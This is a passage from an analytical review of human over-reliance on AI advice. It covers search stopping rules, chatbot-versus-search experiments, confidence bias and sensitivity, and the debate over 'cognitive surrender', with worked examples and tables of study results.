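|---|---|---|
| Original test | 81 | 81 |
| Program equally confident whether right or wrong | 81 | 72 |
| Program offline, files available | 80 | 60 |

In the middle row, an update has made the program highly confident in four-fifths of cases, whether it is right or wrong. Ben still switches in 24 of the 30 cases where he should, but he also switches in 12 of the 15 where he shouldn't. He makes 72 correct decisions (45 + 24 + 3), fewer than if he had accepted everything. With the program offline, Ben has only his first impressions, which are right 60% of the time. Nadia can read every file, and she gets 80 right if she does as well on the rest as she did on the disagreements.

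The most direct test is to change only the evidence. A researcher could add a bank statement to one file showing that a missed repayment belongs to another customer, and keep the summary, recommendation and confidence score the same. Nadia might still misread the statement, but Ben would have no chance of seeing it. Enough cases of confidently wrong advice would also reveal the difference between them. The original test included only three cases in which Ben was right at first and the program was confidently wrong. His final answer was wrong in all three, but three errors were too few for anyone to notice.

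Ben had some reason to let the confidence score decide for him, because while the score was reliable he did as well as Nadia with much less work. But a bank that saw only the original results couldn't know that his performance depended on the score. The example doesn't show how often pairs like Ben and Nadia occur in practice. In Quan and Chin's main experiment, groups that received different kinds of summary had similar average accuracy and gave the assistant similar ratings, but searched in different ways.

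### Objections and replies

A bank can reasonably judge past decisions by whether they were correct, regardless of how its staff reached them. But it runs a trial to predict later performance, and the prediction can fail if the cases, the program or the staff's habits change. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, review their own experiments on AI advice. In one, over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI only briefly each time and over a longer period. A single session would not have shown this. The bank can't test its staff on every kind of case they will meet, and many of its decisions have no known right answer to score against, so it has reason to study how they think.

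The objection that some people should simply defer is harder to answer. Suppose a program is right about 90% of applications. An officer who checks every recommendation catches half of its errors, but she also overrules a tenth of its correct answers. Her checks gain 5 percentage points (0.10 × 0.5) and lose 9 (0.90 × 0.1), so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. She would be more accurate if she accepted every recommendation, and a study that scored her lower for not opening files would penalise her for the better approach.

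The argument still holds if deferring can count as good self-regulation. An officer who stops checking because she has worked out that her checks do more harm than good has monitored her own work and acted on the result. This differs from deferring out of habit, although the two look the same until the program gets worse. People may also defer most when they are least able to judge whether they should. Zhang and Reicherts found that participants could often rely on recommendations appropriately in easy decisions but over-relied on them much more in difficult ones. Their explanation is that a recommendation does little to help people understand a hard problem, so they have little choice but to accept it.

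Another objection is that researchers already measure much of this. The survey by Lai and colleagues includes studies of confidence, mental effort and time, and one measure it covers comes close to testing how well people judge their own knowledge. For that measure, Kulesza and colleagues asked people questions about how a music recommender worked, multiplied the correctness of each answer by the person's confidence in it, and added up the results. But most of these measures give only a total or a rating at the end. Ben's time on the task included the time he spent on emails, and a researcher could learn something about his monitoring from his confidence only by comparing it, case by case, with whether he was right.

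Researchers could instead record what people open and read, but a log shows only their actions, not their reasoning. Someone can open a file and look at it without paying attention, and staff who learn that their manager counts opened files will open more of them. Logs are much better at ruling things out. If Ben never opened the file, he can't have used what was in it, whatever he says about his method. A researcher would still need something like the added bank statement to find out whether Nadia understood what she opened.

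More searching is not always better, either. Every document takes time to read, and after the first few, most change nothing. Quan and Chin accept this and treat both looking at too much and stopping too early as failures of self-regulation. Professional pilots whom Zhang and Reicherts interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation it made, which could become a burden in a busy cockpit.

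Researchers can score a decision against a known answer, but to score a search they have to decide how much searching was enough. That depends on what each further document was likely to reveal, how much effort it would take to read, and how well the person could use it. Two officers with the same file may therefore have good reason to stop searching at different points, and a standard that suits an expert could make a sensible beginner look careless or slow.

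## Searching for information and deciding when to stop

A loan officer who can't decide on an application might phone the applicant's employer. What she learns shifts her opinion a little, and she then has to either consult another source or make a decision. A search is a series of these rounds, and a person's stopping rule is how she decides when to end it, whether or not she could put the rule into words.

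Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and their simplest answer is to continue while the expected gain exceeds the cost:

rise in the chance of deciding correctly × value of a correct decision > cost of one more source

By this rule, a phone call that couldn't change the officer's decision is worth nothing, even if she learns a lot from it. Later sources usually add less than the first few, a pattern called diminishing returns. Biologists apply the same idea to foraging animals, which do best when they leave a patch of food once it yields less than they could expect elsewhere.

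She has to estimate the gain before she sees the source, which is hard. Psychologists study how people handle this problem in experiments on decisions from experience. Typically, participants draw as many cards as they like from two decks before making a final choice between them. They know about the odds only from the cards they draw. Quan and Chin screened their participants with a task like this. One deck gave 10.5 points on 22% of draws and 3.8 points on the rest, so someone who drew five cards from it had a 29% chance (0.78 to the fifth power) of never seeing the higher value. In such experiments, people often stop early and give rare outcomes too little weight.

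### What one more item is worth

In Quan and Chin's main experiment, participants chose between two options on behalf of an invented person, for example which of two pets would suit Emily, a software engineer with a small home. Each click revealed one sentence about one option, up to 25 per option. Participants began every choice with 120 points, lost 3 for each sentence they revealed, and earned 50 for picking the better option. Bonuses aside, revealing another sentence raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct choice by more than 6 percentage points (3 ÷ 50).

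Few items can meet that standard. Someone who guesses is right half the time, so going from a guess to certainty is worth 25 points, about the same as the points deducted for opening eight items. A participant who opened nine would have scored higher on average by guessing without opening any, even if the ninth made her certain. Participants also earned a bonus of 6 points for identifying the three most important items about each option, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they got 6 points per option or per item. The bonus raises the limit to 12 items if it was awarded per option, or 20 if it was awarded per item.

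Judging one item at a time can also lead someone to stop searching too early. Suppose a correct choice earns 50 points and viewing an item deducts 3. The next item would raise the chance of a correct choice by 2 percentage points, and the one after it by 14. The next item alone adds an average of 1 point, which is less than the 3 deducted, but viewing both adds 8 points and deducts only 6.

Quan and Chin created traps of this kind by changing the order of the items. In one order, the most important items came first and importance then declined, so participants could safely stop once the items became trivial. In another, importance rose a little, fell, and then rose to its highest point, so the same rule would have made participants stop before they saw the best evidence. In a third, random order, the importance of one item didn't help predict the next, so participants could only weigh the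 price of an item against how much they were likely to learn from an average one. Every participant saw all three orders, each for a different decision.

### Gist and verbatim summaries

Some participants had help from SERA (Self-Regulatory Assistant), a chatbot that appeared beside the two lists. They could type notes about the items they thought important and ask for a summary of those notes at any time. After each summary, SERA displayed a question about their priorities or what they still needed to know.

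The summaries came in two forms, which Quan and Chin took from fuzzy-trace theory. This theory of memory holds that people store both the general meaning of what they read (the gist) and the exact details (the verbatim trace). A gist summary of two apartments describes what sort of tenant each would suit, while a verbatim summary lists the rents, fees and features.

A gist summary is quicker to absorb than a verbatim one but harder to check. The instructions for SERA's gist version include a model answer that recommends apartment A to people who value affordability, among other things, although with fees apartment A costs $1,500 a month and apartment B costs $1,300. The model answer for the verbatim version lists these figures, so a reader could notice that B is cheaper.

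### What changed with SERA

The preliminary experiment had 54 participants, who chose an apartment, a stock and a medication online and paid nothing to search. People with SERA chose more accurately than people without it, mainly when the items came in random order. When the important items came first, accuracy was high in every group. Many participants found the search easy, and some relied on what they already knew. For the main experiment, Quan and Chin therefore used less familiar choices, charged for each item, and had a researcher watch participants through a shared screen.

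The main experiment also had 54 participants, 18 with gist summaries, 18 with verbatim summaries and 18 with no assistant. SERA raised accuracy by an estimated 18 percentage points. The gain was again larger in random order, where gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones. But each group made only 18 choices in random order, one per person, so a few lucky guesses could account for much of that difference. Across all three orders, accuracy was almost identical with the two kinds of summary, but people with gist summaries were more confident, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale.

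People with SERA also searched more. They opened about 9.4 more items per choice and switched between the options about 5.6 more times. Two coders classified how each participant began the search:

| Start of the search | No assistant | Gist | Verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one option, then the other | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| Systematic comparison of the two | 19% | 11% | 31% |
| Frequent switching without a clear pattern | 7% | 20% | 2% |

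Verbatim summaries were associated with more systematic comparison, and gist summaries with looser switching. The differences are statistically significant (p = .003), but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treats the 162 searches as independent, even though each person contributed three.

A designer who saw only the acceptance ratings would have had no reason to think that the summaries affected how people searched. On the UTAUT questionnaire, participants rated SERA's ease of use at 6.10 out of 7 with gist summaries and 6.00 with verbatim ones, and its usefulness at 5.38 and 5.14 respectively.

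The results on stopping are the weakest. Quan and Chin defined an optimal range for the number of items and counted how often people stopped within it. People with gist summaries did so in 44.4% of choices and people with verbatim summaries in 41.7%, which works out to 16 and 15 choices out of 36. In the preliminary experiment, the gap looked larger when the best evidence came late, but neither difference was significant. The paper also associates gist summaries with less oversampling when items came in random order, but it defines no optimal range for that order.

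The range itself is questionable because it ignores the points participants spent to open items. It began at five items and ended where further items no longer improved accuracy, somewhere between 12 and 24. A participant could spend 60 points opening 20 items while trying to win a 50-point prize, and still count as having stopped at the right time.

Participants' explanations for stopping are more suggestive. Some with gist summaries stopped when "the summary made sense", while some with verbatim summaries continued "until I read everything". These sound like different stopping rules, though people may think up such reasons afterwards.

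### Did the extra searching pay?

Quan and Chin don't calculate whether the extra searching was worthwhile, but the payoffs allow a rough estimate. The 9.4 extra items reduced scores by about 28 points (9.38 × 3), while the gain in accuracy added 9 points (0.18 × 50). Before bonuses, people with SERA would have ended each choice about 19 points worse off than people without it. Even going from a guess to certainty would have added only 25 points, which is less than the deduction for the extra items.

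Both figures are regression coefficients from the same comparison of SERA with no assistant. The paper doesn't give the numerical weights behind that comparison, but different weights would change the cost and the gain by the same factor, so the cost would still be about three times the gain. The size of the bonuses matters more, because people with SERA would have needed about 19 more bonus points per choice to break even, which is impossible if the maximum was 12 and possible if it was 36. Participants' actual points would resolve this, but the paper doesn't report them by group. It does report that more confident participants earned fewer points (r = −.42), which is not what one would expect if confidence were a good guide to when they had seen enough.

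SERA seems to have helped people choose correctly, but probably not to stop searching at a sensible point, given what each item cost. Whether that counts against it depends on the stakes. The extra searching would have been worthwhile if each item had cost less than about one point, or if a correct choice had been worth more than about 156 points. It may well be worthwhile for a doctor choosing between two treatments. Participants may also have cared more about being right than about points, particularly with a researcher watching.

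The experiment can't show which part of SERA helped. The control group had no place to take notes, no summaries and no questions about what they still needed to know, so any of these could explain the gain. People may also have chosen better simply because they read more. What counts as a better choice, such as the right pet for Emily, is also partly a matter of opinion, because two researchers rated the importance of the items themselves and had removed the statements of what each invented person wanted.

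Still, the log is unusually detailed. It records the time of every click, so researchers can see how many items a participant opened, in what order, and where she stopped. They could test whether people tend to stop after a run of trivial items, which would reveal more about their stopping rules than a count of items does. Like any log, it doesn't show what participants thought of the items.

### Chatbot or web search

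In the SERA experiments, participants had to open the evidence piece by piece. A chatbot can combine many sources into a single answer, so its user has to decide after one question whether to continue. Several experiments have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or to ordinary search and recorded what they did.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery business and choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model. Everyone could make up to ten searches per pair. In the last pair, the model often got one car's cargo space wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up, which made the roomier car look smaller.

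| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the first four pairs, the people who stopped sooner did just as well in half the time. A researcher who had tested only those pairs would have concluded that these people searched more efficiently, which was true as long as the model was right.

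In the query log for the last pair, 30 of the 51 people with the language model asked one question, and 23 of those chose the wrong car. Ten asked two questions, and four of them chose wrongly. All 11 who asked four or more chose correctly, but their queries had returned correct information from the start, so they had no mistake to catch. Spatharioti and colleagues found nobody who saw a wrong answer and then asked again to check it. People who asked more questions did better because they got better answers, perhaps by splitting the problem into simpler parts. From the number of queries alone, a reader could mistake this for careful checking.

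The log doesn't show whether people ignored the odd figure or never noticed it. They rated the tool's reliability as highly as the other group rated the search engine's, which suggests they never noticed.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, some participants saw the model's less certain figures highlighted in red. On the pair where the model tended to err, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, compared with 53% and 58% in the two groups that had it. Among people with highlighting who began with a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so in each case. So people could adjust their search to the quality of an answer when highlighting showed them which figures were less certain. Asking again was unusually likely to produce the right answer, however, because the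 researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that pair.

A chatbot can lengthen a search. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to pick a live event from several thousand, with a chance of winning real tickets. Some had only menus for the date and type of event, some had only a chatbot, and some had both. People with only the chatbot spent 26% more time than the others. People with both valued the events they picked about 22% more than people with only the chatbot did. The study measured this value with a method that rewards participants for stating honestly what they would pay. Newer models did no better than an older one.

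The results probably differ because people comparing two cars knew exactly what to ask, whereas many of those looking for an evening out had to discover what was on. Without a menu, they asked for things they already had in mind, including kinds of event that the catalogue didn't contain. They also often picked one of the first suggestions, which Allu and Kagan attribute to the effort of writing requests. People who wanted a particular artist or team did as well with the chatbot as without it. In the log, narrow requests and choices from the top of the list were both associated with lower valuations, which supports this explanation. But the researchers didn't assign those habits at random, and people with little interest in live events might both search lazily and value the result less.

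This experiment has no correct choice of concert, but researchers can still compare how much people value what they found. Satisfaction ratings mostly agreed with those valuations, unlike many usability ratings in studies of AI advice. That may be because the person going to the concert is the best judge of it.

Records of queries and search times omit most of what people do with the answers. For *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) instead collected daily diaries and screenshots from people who spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries turned off. The researchers sorted the diary entries by stage of search, including how people told sources apart, verified what they found, and finished. On average, the ChatGPT group learned less, especially on questions that required applying or evaluating what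 they knew. They also let the chatbot select much of the information and felt less in control of the search.

Diaries can show why someone trusted a page or gave up on a question, which a query log can't. But they contain only what people noticed and remembered to write down. These diaries also reveal little about when people would stop on their own, because participants had to spend at least ten minutes a day on the task. The test measured what people had learned, but someone who only needs to choose a meal plan may be content to learn less if the plan is good.

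### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Outside experiments, people can use a chatbot and the web together, so stopping often means accepting the chatbot's answer without looking elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were correct. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a web search, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

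Checking was largely a personal habit. 82 people visited sources other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Someone who regulates their search well would check most when an answer is likely to be wrong, but few participants seem to have done this.

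Never checking may still be a reasonable habit in daily life. Suppose a web search catches half of a chatbot's errors and never misleads anyone. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, as in this experiment, checking raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. If it is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. At the prices in the SERA experiment, a check priced at 3 points would be well worth it in the first case and a waste in the second. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions that current models get wrong and had to write most of theirs, which suggests that everyday factual questions are closer to the second case. Participants had no way to know that this chatbot was wrong so often.

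The number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and they drew the wrong options from misleading search results, so this may not mean that people search the web badly. The extension's record shows that 63 people never visited an ordinary web page, but not whether the others really checked anything or only glanced at the pages.

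### Searching for health information

Knowing when to stop searching is especially hard with health questions, because a person may not know which symptom matters or what a complete answer would look like. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) watched 15 people think aloud as they looked up medical problems with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each participant imagined having two of six conditions, such as migraines or high blood pressure.

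Seven participants said that the chatbot sometimes told them more than they had expected, for example by adding treatments and warnings to an answer about causes. Some couldn't tell whether the reply had answered their question. Eight let the chatbot's follow-up questions steer the conversation. One had meant to ask about treatment but followed the chatbot when it brought up her lifestyle. Under the stopping formula, this is a failure to choose the next source. A log would show a long and apparently thorough conversation, but she was no longer searching for what she needed to decide.

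Some participants made rules for themselves. Four decided to stop consulting the chatbot once it mentioned medications or tests. This rule marked the point at which they no longer wanted a chatbot's advice, regardless of how much more they could learn, and it spared them from judging each reply. Three others scanned the replies for words such as "doctor" or "blood test" and treated them as a signal to act. This is quick, but if a chatbot recommends a doctor in almost every reply, they would take almost every reply as a signal to act.

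Others couldn't tell when to stop. Five felt they were going in circles, because the chatbot gave much the same reply however they reworded the question. Four restarted the conversation because details they added late seemed to have no effect. One had hoped the chatbot would tell him which details he had given and which were still missing.

Participants thought aloud as they searched, explaining why they asked, checked or gave up, which the logs don't show. But thinking aloud may have made them more careful, as in usability tests, and people with real symptoms would be more anxious and might search for much longer. Ramesh and colleagues didn't score whether anyone reached a sensible decision, such as when to see a doctor, so the study can't show which of these rules worked. Before using the chatbot, participants filled in a questionnaire on how well they monitor and manage their own thinking.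 They gave themselves an average of 16 out of 19, and the difficulties they later described were not apparent from those scores.

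## Judging one's own answers and effort when AI helps

People usually stop searching when they feel sure enough of an answer, so how well they decide when to stop depends on how accurate that feeling is. Researchers test its accuracy by asking people how well they think they did and comparing their estimates with their scores. Asking people how well they monitor their own thinking is a poor test, because someone who misjudges her answers may misjudge her monitoring too.

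### Bias and sensitivity

Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications with a program's help and rates her confidence in each decision from 0 to 100. Afterwards she guesses that she got eight right, but she got six.

| Her decisions | Confidence ratings |
|---|---|
| Six right | 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 65 |
| Four wrong | 88, 82, 78, 62 |

Her bias is the number she thinks she got right minus the number she did get right, which is +2. Her sensitivity is how far she is surer of her right decisions than of her wrong ones. To measure it, a researcher pairs each right decision with each wrong one, which gives 24 pairs (6 × 4), and counts those in which the right decision has the higher rating:

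sensitivity = 15 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.63

This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Papers often call it the AUC, for "area under the curve". Random ratings would score 0.5 on average, and someone who was always more confident when right than when wrong would score 1.

Either measure can be good while the other is poor. If the officer lowered every rating by 20 points and guessed that she got six right, her bias would disappear, but her sensitivity would stay the same because the order of the ratings wouldn't change. If she rated every decision at 60, she would have no bias but also no sensitivity.

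Bias affects how much she checks, and sensitivity affects whether she checks the right cases. If she has time to recheck four applications and picks the ones she is least sure of (62, 65, 75 and 78), she finds two of her four errors. She would find 1.6 on average by picking four at random, so a sensitivity of 0.63 helps her only a little.

AI could disturb both measures. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally make people check. Smooth wording may make people surer of every answer, which increases bias. If wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones, people also lose a cue for telling them apart, which lowers sensitivity. Experimental support for this account is mixed.

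### Smarter but none the wiser

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured both bias and sensitivity. In their first experiment, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the LSAT with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and at the end estimated how many they had solved.

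They solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without help in an earlier study. They thought they had solved 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5. Their sensitivity was 0.62, about the same as the loan officer's, and for 36 of them, confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

In the researchers' statistical model, bias was about twice as large as in the earlier sample, which suggests AI makes people overestimate themselves. But for the second experiment, the researchers recruited a new comparison group and promised everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

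| Average per participant | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Bias | +3.82 | +3.91 |
| Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so people with it overestimated themselves about as much as people without it. "None the wiser" is a fair summary if it means people with AI judged themselves no better than others did. The second experiment doesn't support the stronger claim in the title of the announcement by the researchers' university, Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

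The first experiment also gives reason to doubt that fluent text caused the overestimation. Participants predicted that they would solve 15.96 problems with AI before they saw any of them, so most of the overestimate came before they read any AI text. Afterwards, they thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Some of what looks like poor self-judgement may therefore be a mistaken belief about the AI. Telling people how often ChatGPT gets such problems right could correct that belief, but improving how they monitor their own reasoning would need a different remedy.

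People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments. In the second, they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (−0.21). Each of these correlations accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The ratings were self-reports, and people who think highly of their knowledge may think highly of their scores for the same reason. Nobody in the study received any teaching about AI, so the results are weak evidence against teaching people about it.

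Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI removed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, but this result depends on the analysis. In a direct comparison, the lowest-scoring quarter of people using AI still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter. The effect disappeared only in a model that separates a general bias from the extra noise in unskilled people's judgements. The researchers suggest that AI may have made everyone similarly skilled and similarly unaware of how well they were doing.

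Time was a poor guide to effort in these experiments. In the first, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the chatbot, for example by pasting in the question and taking its answer. Yet participants in the second took about 52 minutes with ChatGPT and 25 without it. Judged by time alone, the people with AI might seem to have thought harder.

Other experiments show that the size and even the direction of bias depend on the task. In the experiment on reasoning traces, every group overestimated its score. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and the group with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but neither bias nor sensitivity differed detectably between the five groups. AI may still affect self-judgement in ways these measures miss.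 *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

### Explanations that change people's view of themselves

If a loan officer can let a program decide some cases, she needs to know which ones she would get wrong herself. People seem to find this hard. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* reports experiments in which people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand over, but not when people chose. Dislike of algorithms didn't explain people's poor choices.

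von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested whether explanations help people make this choice. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments each, where a prediction within 10% counted as correct. For each apartment, the agents either kept the prediction or delegated it to an AI without seeing what the AI would say. Beforehand, about half of them saw charts of how each feature, such as living space or year of construction, affected the AI's prices on average. These charts described the AI's general logic, so they couldn't persuade anyone to accept a particular price.

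| Estate agents | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own predictions correct | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share correct | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Bias, in percentage points | +43.3 | +29.3 |
| Share of apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, including delegated cases | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents who saw the charts became less confident and delegated more. Neither their own predictions nor their guesses about what the AI would predict improved detectably. The gain came mostly from which apartments they kept to predict themselves, where the average error fell from €477,712 to €289,856. Explanations may therefore help people decide when to use AI even if, as in the pooled studies of advice, they add little to accuracy once people have seen the advice.

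The better match between confidence and performance explains only about 23% of the extra delegation, by the researchers' estimate. The charts also raised trust in the AI, which accounted for about 31% in a separate analysis. The agents would have done even better if they had delegated everything, because the AI's average error on its own was €113,524. Almost anything that made people delegate more would therefore have looked like an improvement in this task.

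The result on bias has a similar problem. When people are badly overconfident, anything that lowers their confidence reduces bias, even if they learn nothing about which cases they find hard. Sensitivity is a stricter test. Von Zahn and colleagues looked at something close to it in a second experiment, where finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The researchers sorted the loans by how often people in an earlier test had judged them correctly.

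| Loans | Accuracy in the earlier test | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier for people | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

Without an explanation, people were only 2.3 points more confident about the easier loans than about the harder ones, although accuracy on them had been 34 points higher. With an explanation, the difference in confidence grew to 5.2 points, a small improvement in sensitivity. But people had already been too doubtful about the easier loans, and the explanation made them more doubtful. Overall bias fell from 11.8 points to 4.2, delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct predictions, counting delegated loans, rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

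The drop in confidence occurred mainly among people who said that the AI's approach differed from their own. A loan officer who learns that a program gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, a factor she had ignored, may reasonably wonder what else she has missed. But participants rated the similarity after seeing the explanation, and the researchers could not assign it at random, so people who already doubted their methods may have been more likely to see a difference. The researchers also acknowledge the danger that an explanation from a badly trained model would differ from an expert's reasoning too, and could make the expert doubt a correct judgment.

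### A chatbot with hidden errors

Estate agents had to delegate without seeing the AI's answer, but chatbot users can read the reply before deciding how much more thinking to do. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials.

Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which suggests an intuitive but wrong answer. For example, when told that a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together and that the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot on any question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short justification.

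In the first experiment, 238 people had access to a chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on a little over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Counting all questions, whether or not they opened it, people with access got 71.0% right where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. Access thus raised accuracy by 25 points in the first case and lowered it by 14 in the second, though the paper's abstract gives the drop as 15.

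Their confidence also rose, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. If the chatbot was right half the time, people who had it answered about 51% correctly, so their accuracy rose by about 5 points while their confidence rose by nearly 12. If we treat the ratings as estimates of the share correct, which is only roughly fair, bias grew from about 20 points to 26. In the second LSAT experiment, by contrast, bias was about the same with and without AI. The difference may be because the researchers had made this chatbot unusually unreliable, while people presumably expected an ordinary one.

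That confidence rating covered the whole test, so it can't show whether people felt sure of the particular answers they got wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer. Confidence averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. But each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, so people still had some sense of which answers were right.

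The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone also answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot. The table compares accuracy on that question with the accuracy of people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

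| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column, but did not detectably change how well people told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Under time pressure, people with a reliable chatbot did far better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot, while people with an unreliable chatbot got almost nothing right.

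The bonus and feedback made people more selective. Those who opened the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). Few designs for improving reliance achieve both. But because people received the bonus and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

### The dispute over "cognitive surrender"

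Shaw and Nave describe what they observed as cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the reasoning, as when they use a calculator. Both terms describe how people think, but the experiments classified cases by the answers people gave. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, following it counted as surrender (73.2% of such cases) and overruling it with the right answer counted as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

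Someone can follow a wrong answer after thinking about it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make on their own. A participant could work through the pen problem, arrive at 20 cents, then open the chatbot and see the same answer, and the experiments would count this as surrender.

The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, but people opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of those questions. If the advice had no effect when they didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in 100 cases where people consulted a wrong chatbot, their final answer matched the chatbot's in about 80, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those. In the other 53 or so, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Some of those people may also have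 skipped the reasoning, but we can't tell from their answers.

Another objection is that following the chatbot could have been reasonable. Nobody told participants it would be wrong half the time, and they presumably expected much better from their experience of chatbots. Even with that error rate, someone who copied every answer would have got about 50% right, slightly more than people managed alone. In the first LSAT experiment too, ChatGPT alone scored higher than the average person using it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the system is better than the person. But "surrender" covers both careless users and those who sensibly decide to defer, so the label can't be used to tell which users need help.

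*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between appropriate delegation and deference beyond a system's demonstrated ability. By that standard, a loan officer is delegating appropriately when she accepts a program's advice on salaried applicants, where it has a good record. She defers too much if she also accepts its advice on self-employed applicants without knowing its record with them, even if the advice turns out to be right.

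There is also evidence for surrender. The questions are easy to check, because anyone who adds 20 cents to $2.20 will see that the total is too high, so someone who trusted the chatbot but kept thinking might have caught such errors more often. Across the three experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy less among people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and more among those with more trust in AI. This fits the idea that people often follow wrong advice because they don't scrutinise it, though people who reason well would also be less likely to make the intuitive mistake themselves.

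The third experiment suggests that some of the missing effort had little to do with AI. On the question without a chatbot, the bonus and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people in the control group had been making avoidable mistakes even without AI.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the term for behaviour they can observe even less closely. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, treats a decline in learning as a sign of cognitive surrender across a whole population. The decline is a serious problem, but it could also come from students deliberately using AI to finish homework they didn't care about.

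### Observations that would separate the explanations

Someone may accept an AI's wrong answer for at least three reasons. She may have stopped reasoning, made the same mistake herself, or deferred because she expected the AI to be right more often than she was. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the experiment.

| Change to the experiment | She stopped reasoning | She made the same mistake | She chose to defer |
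|---|---|---|---|
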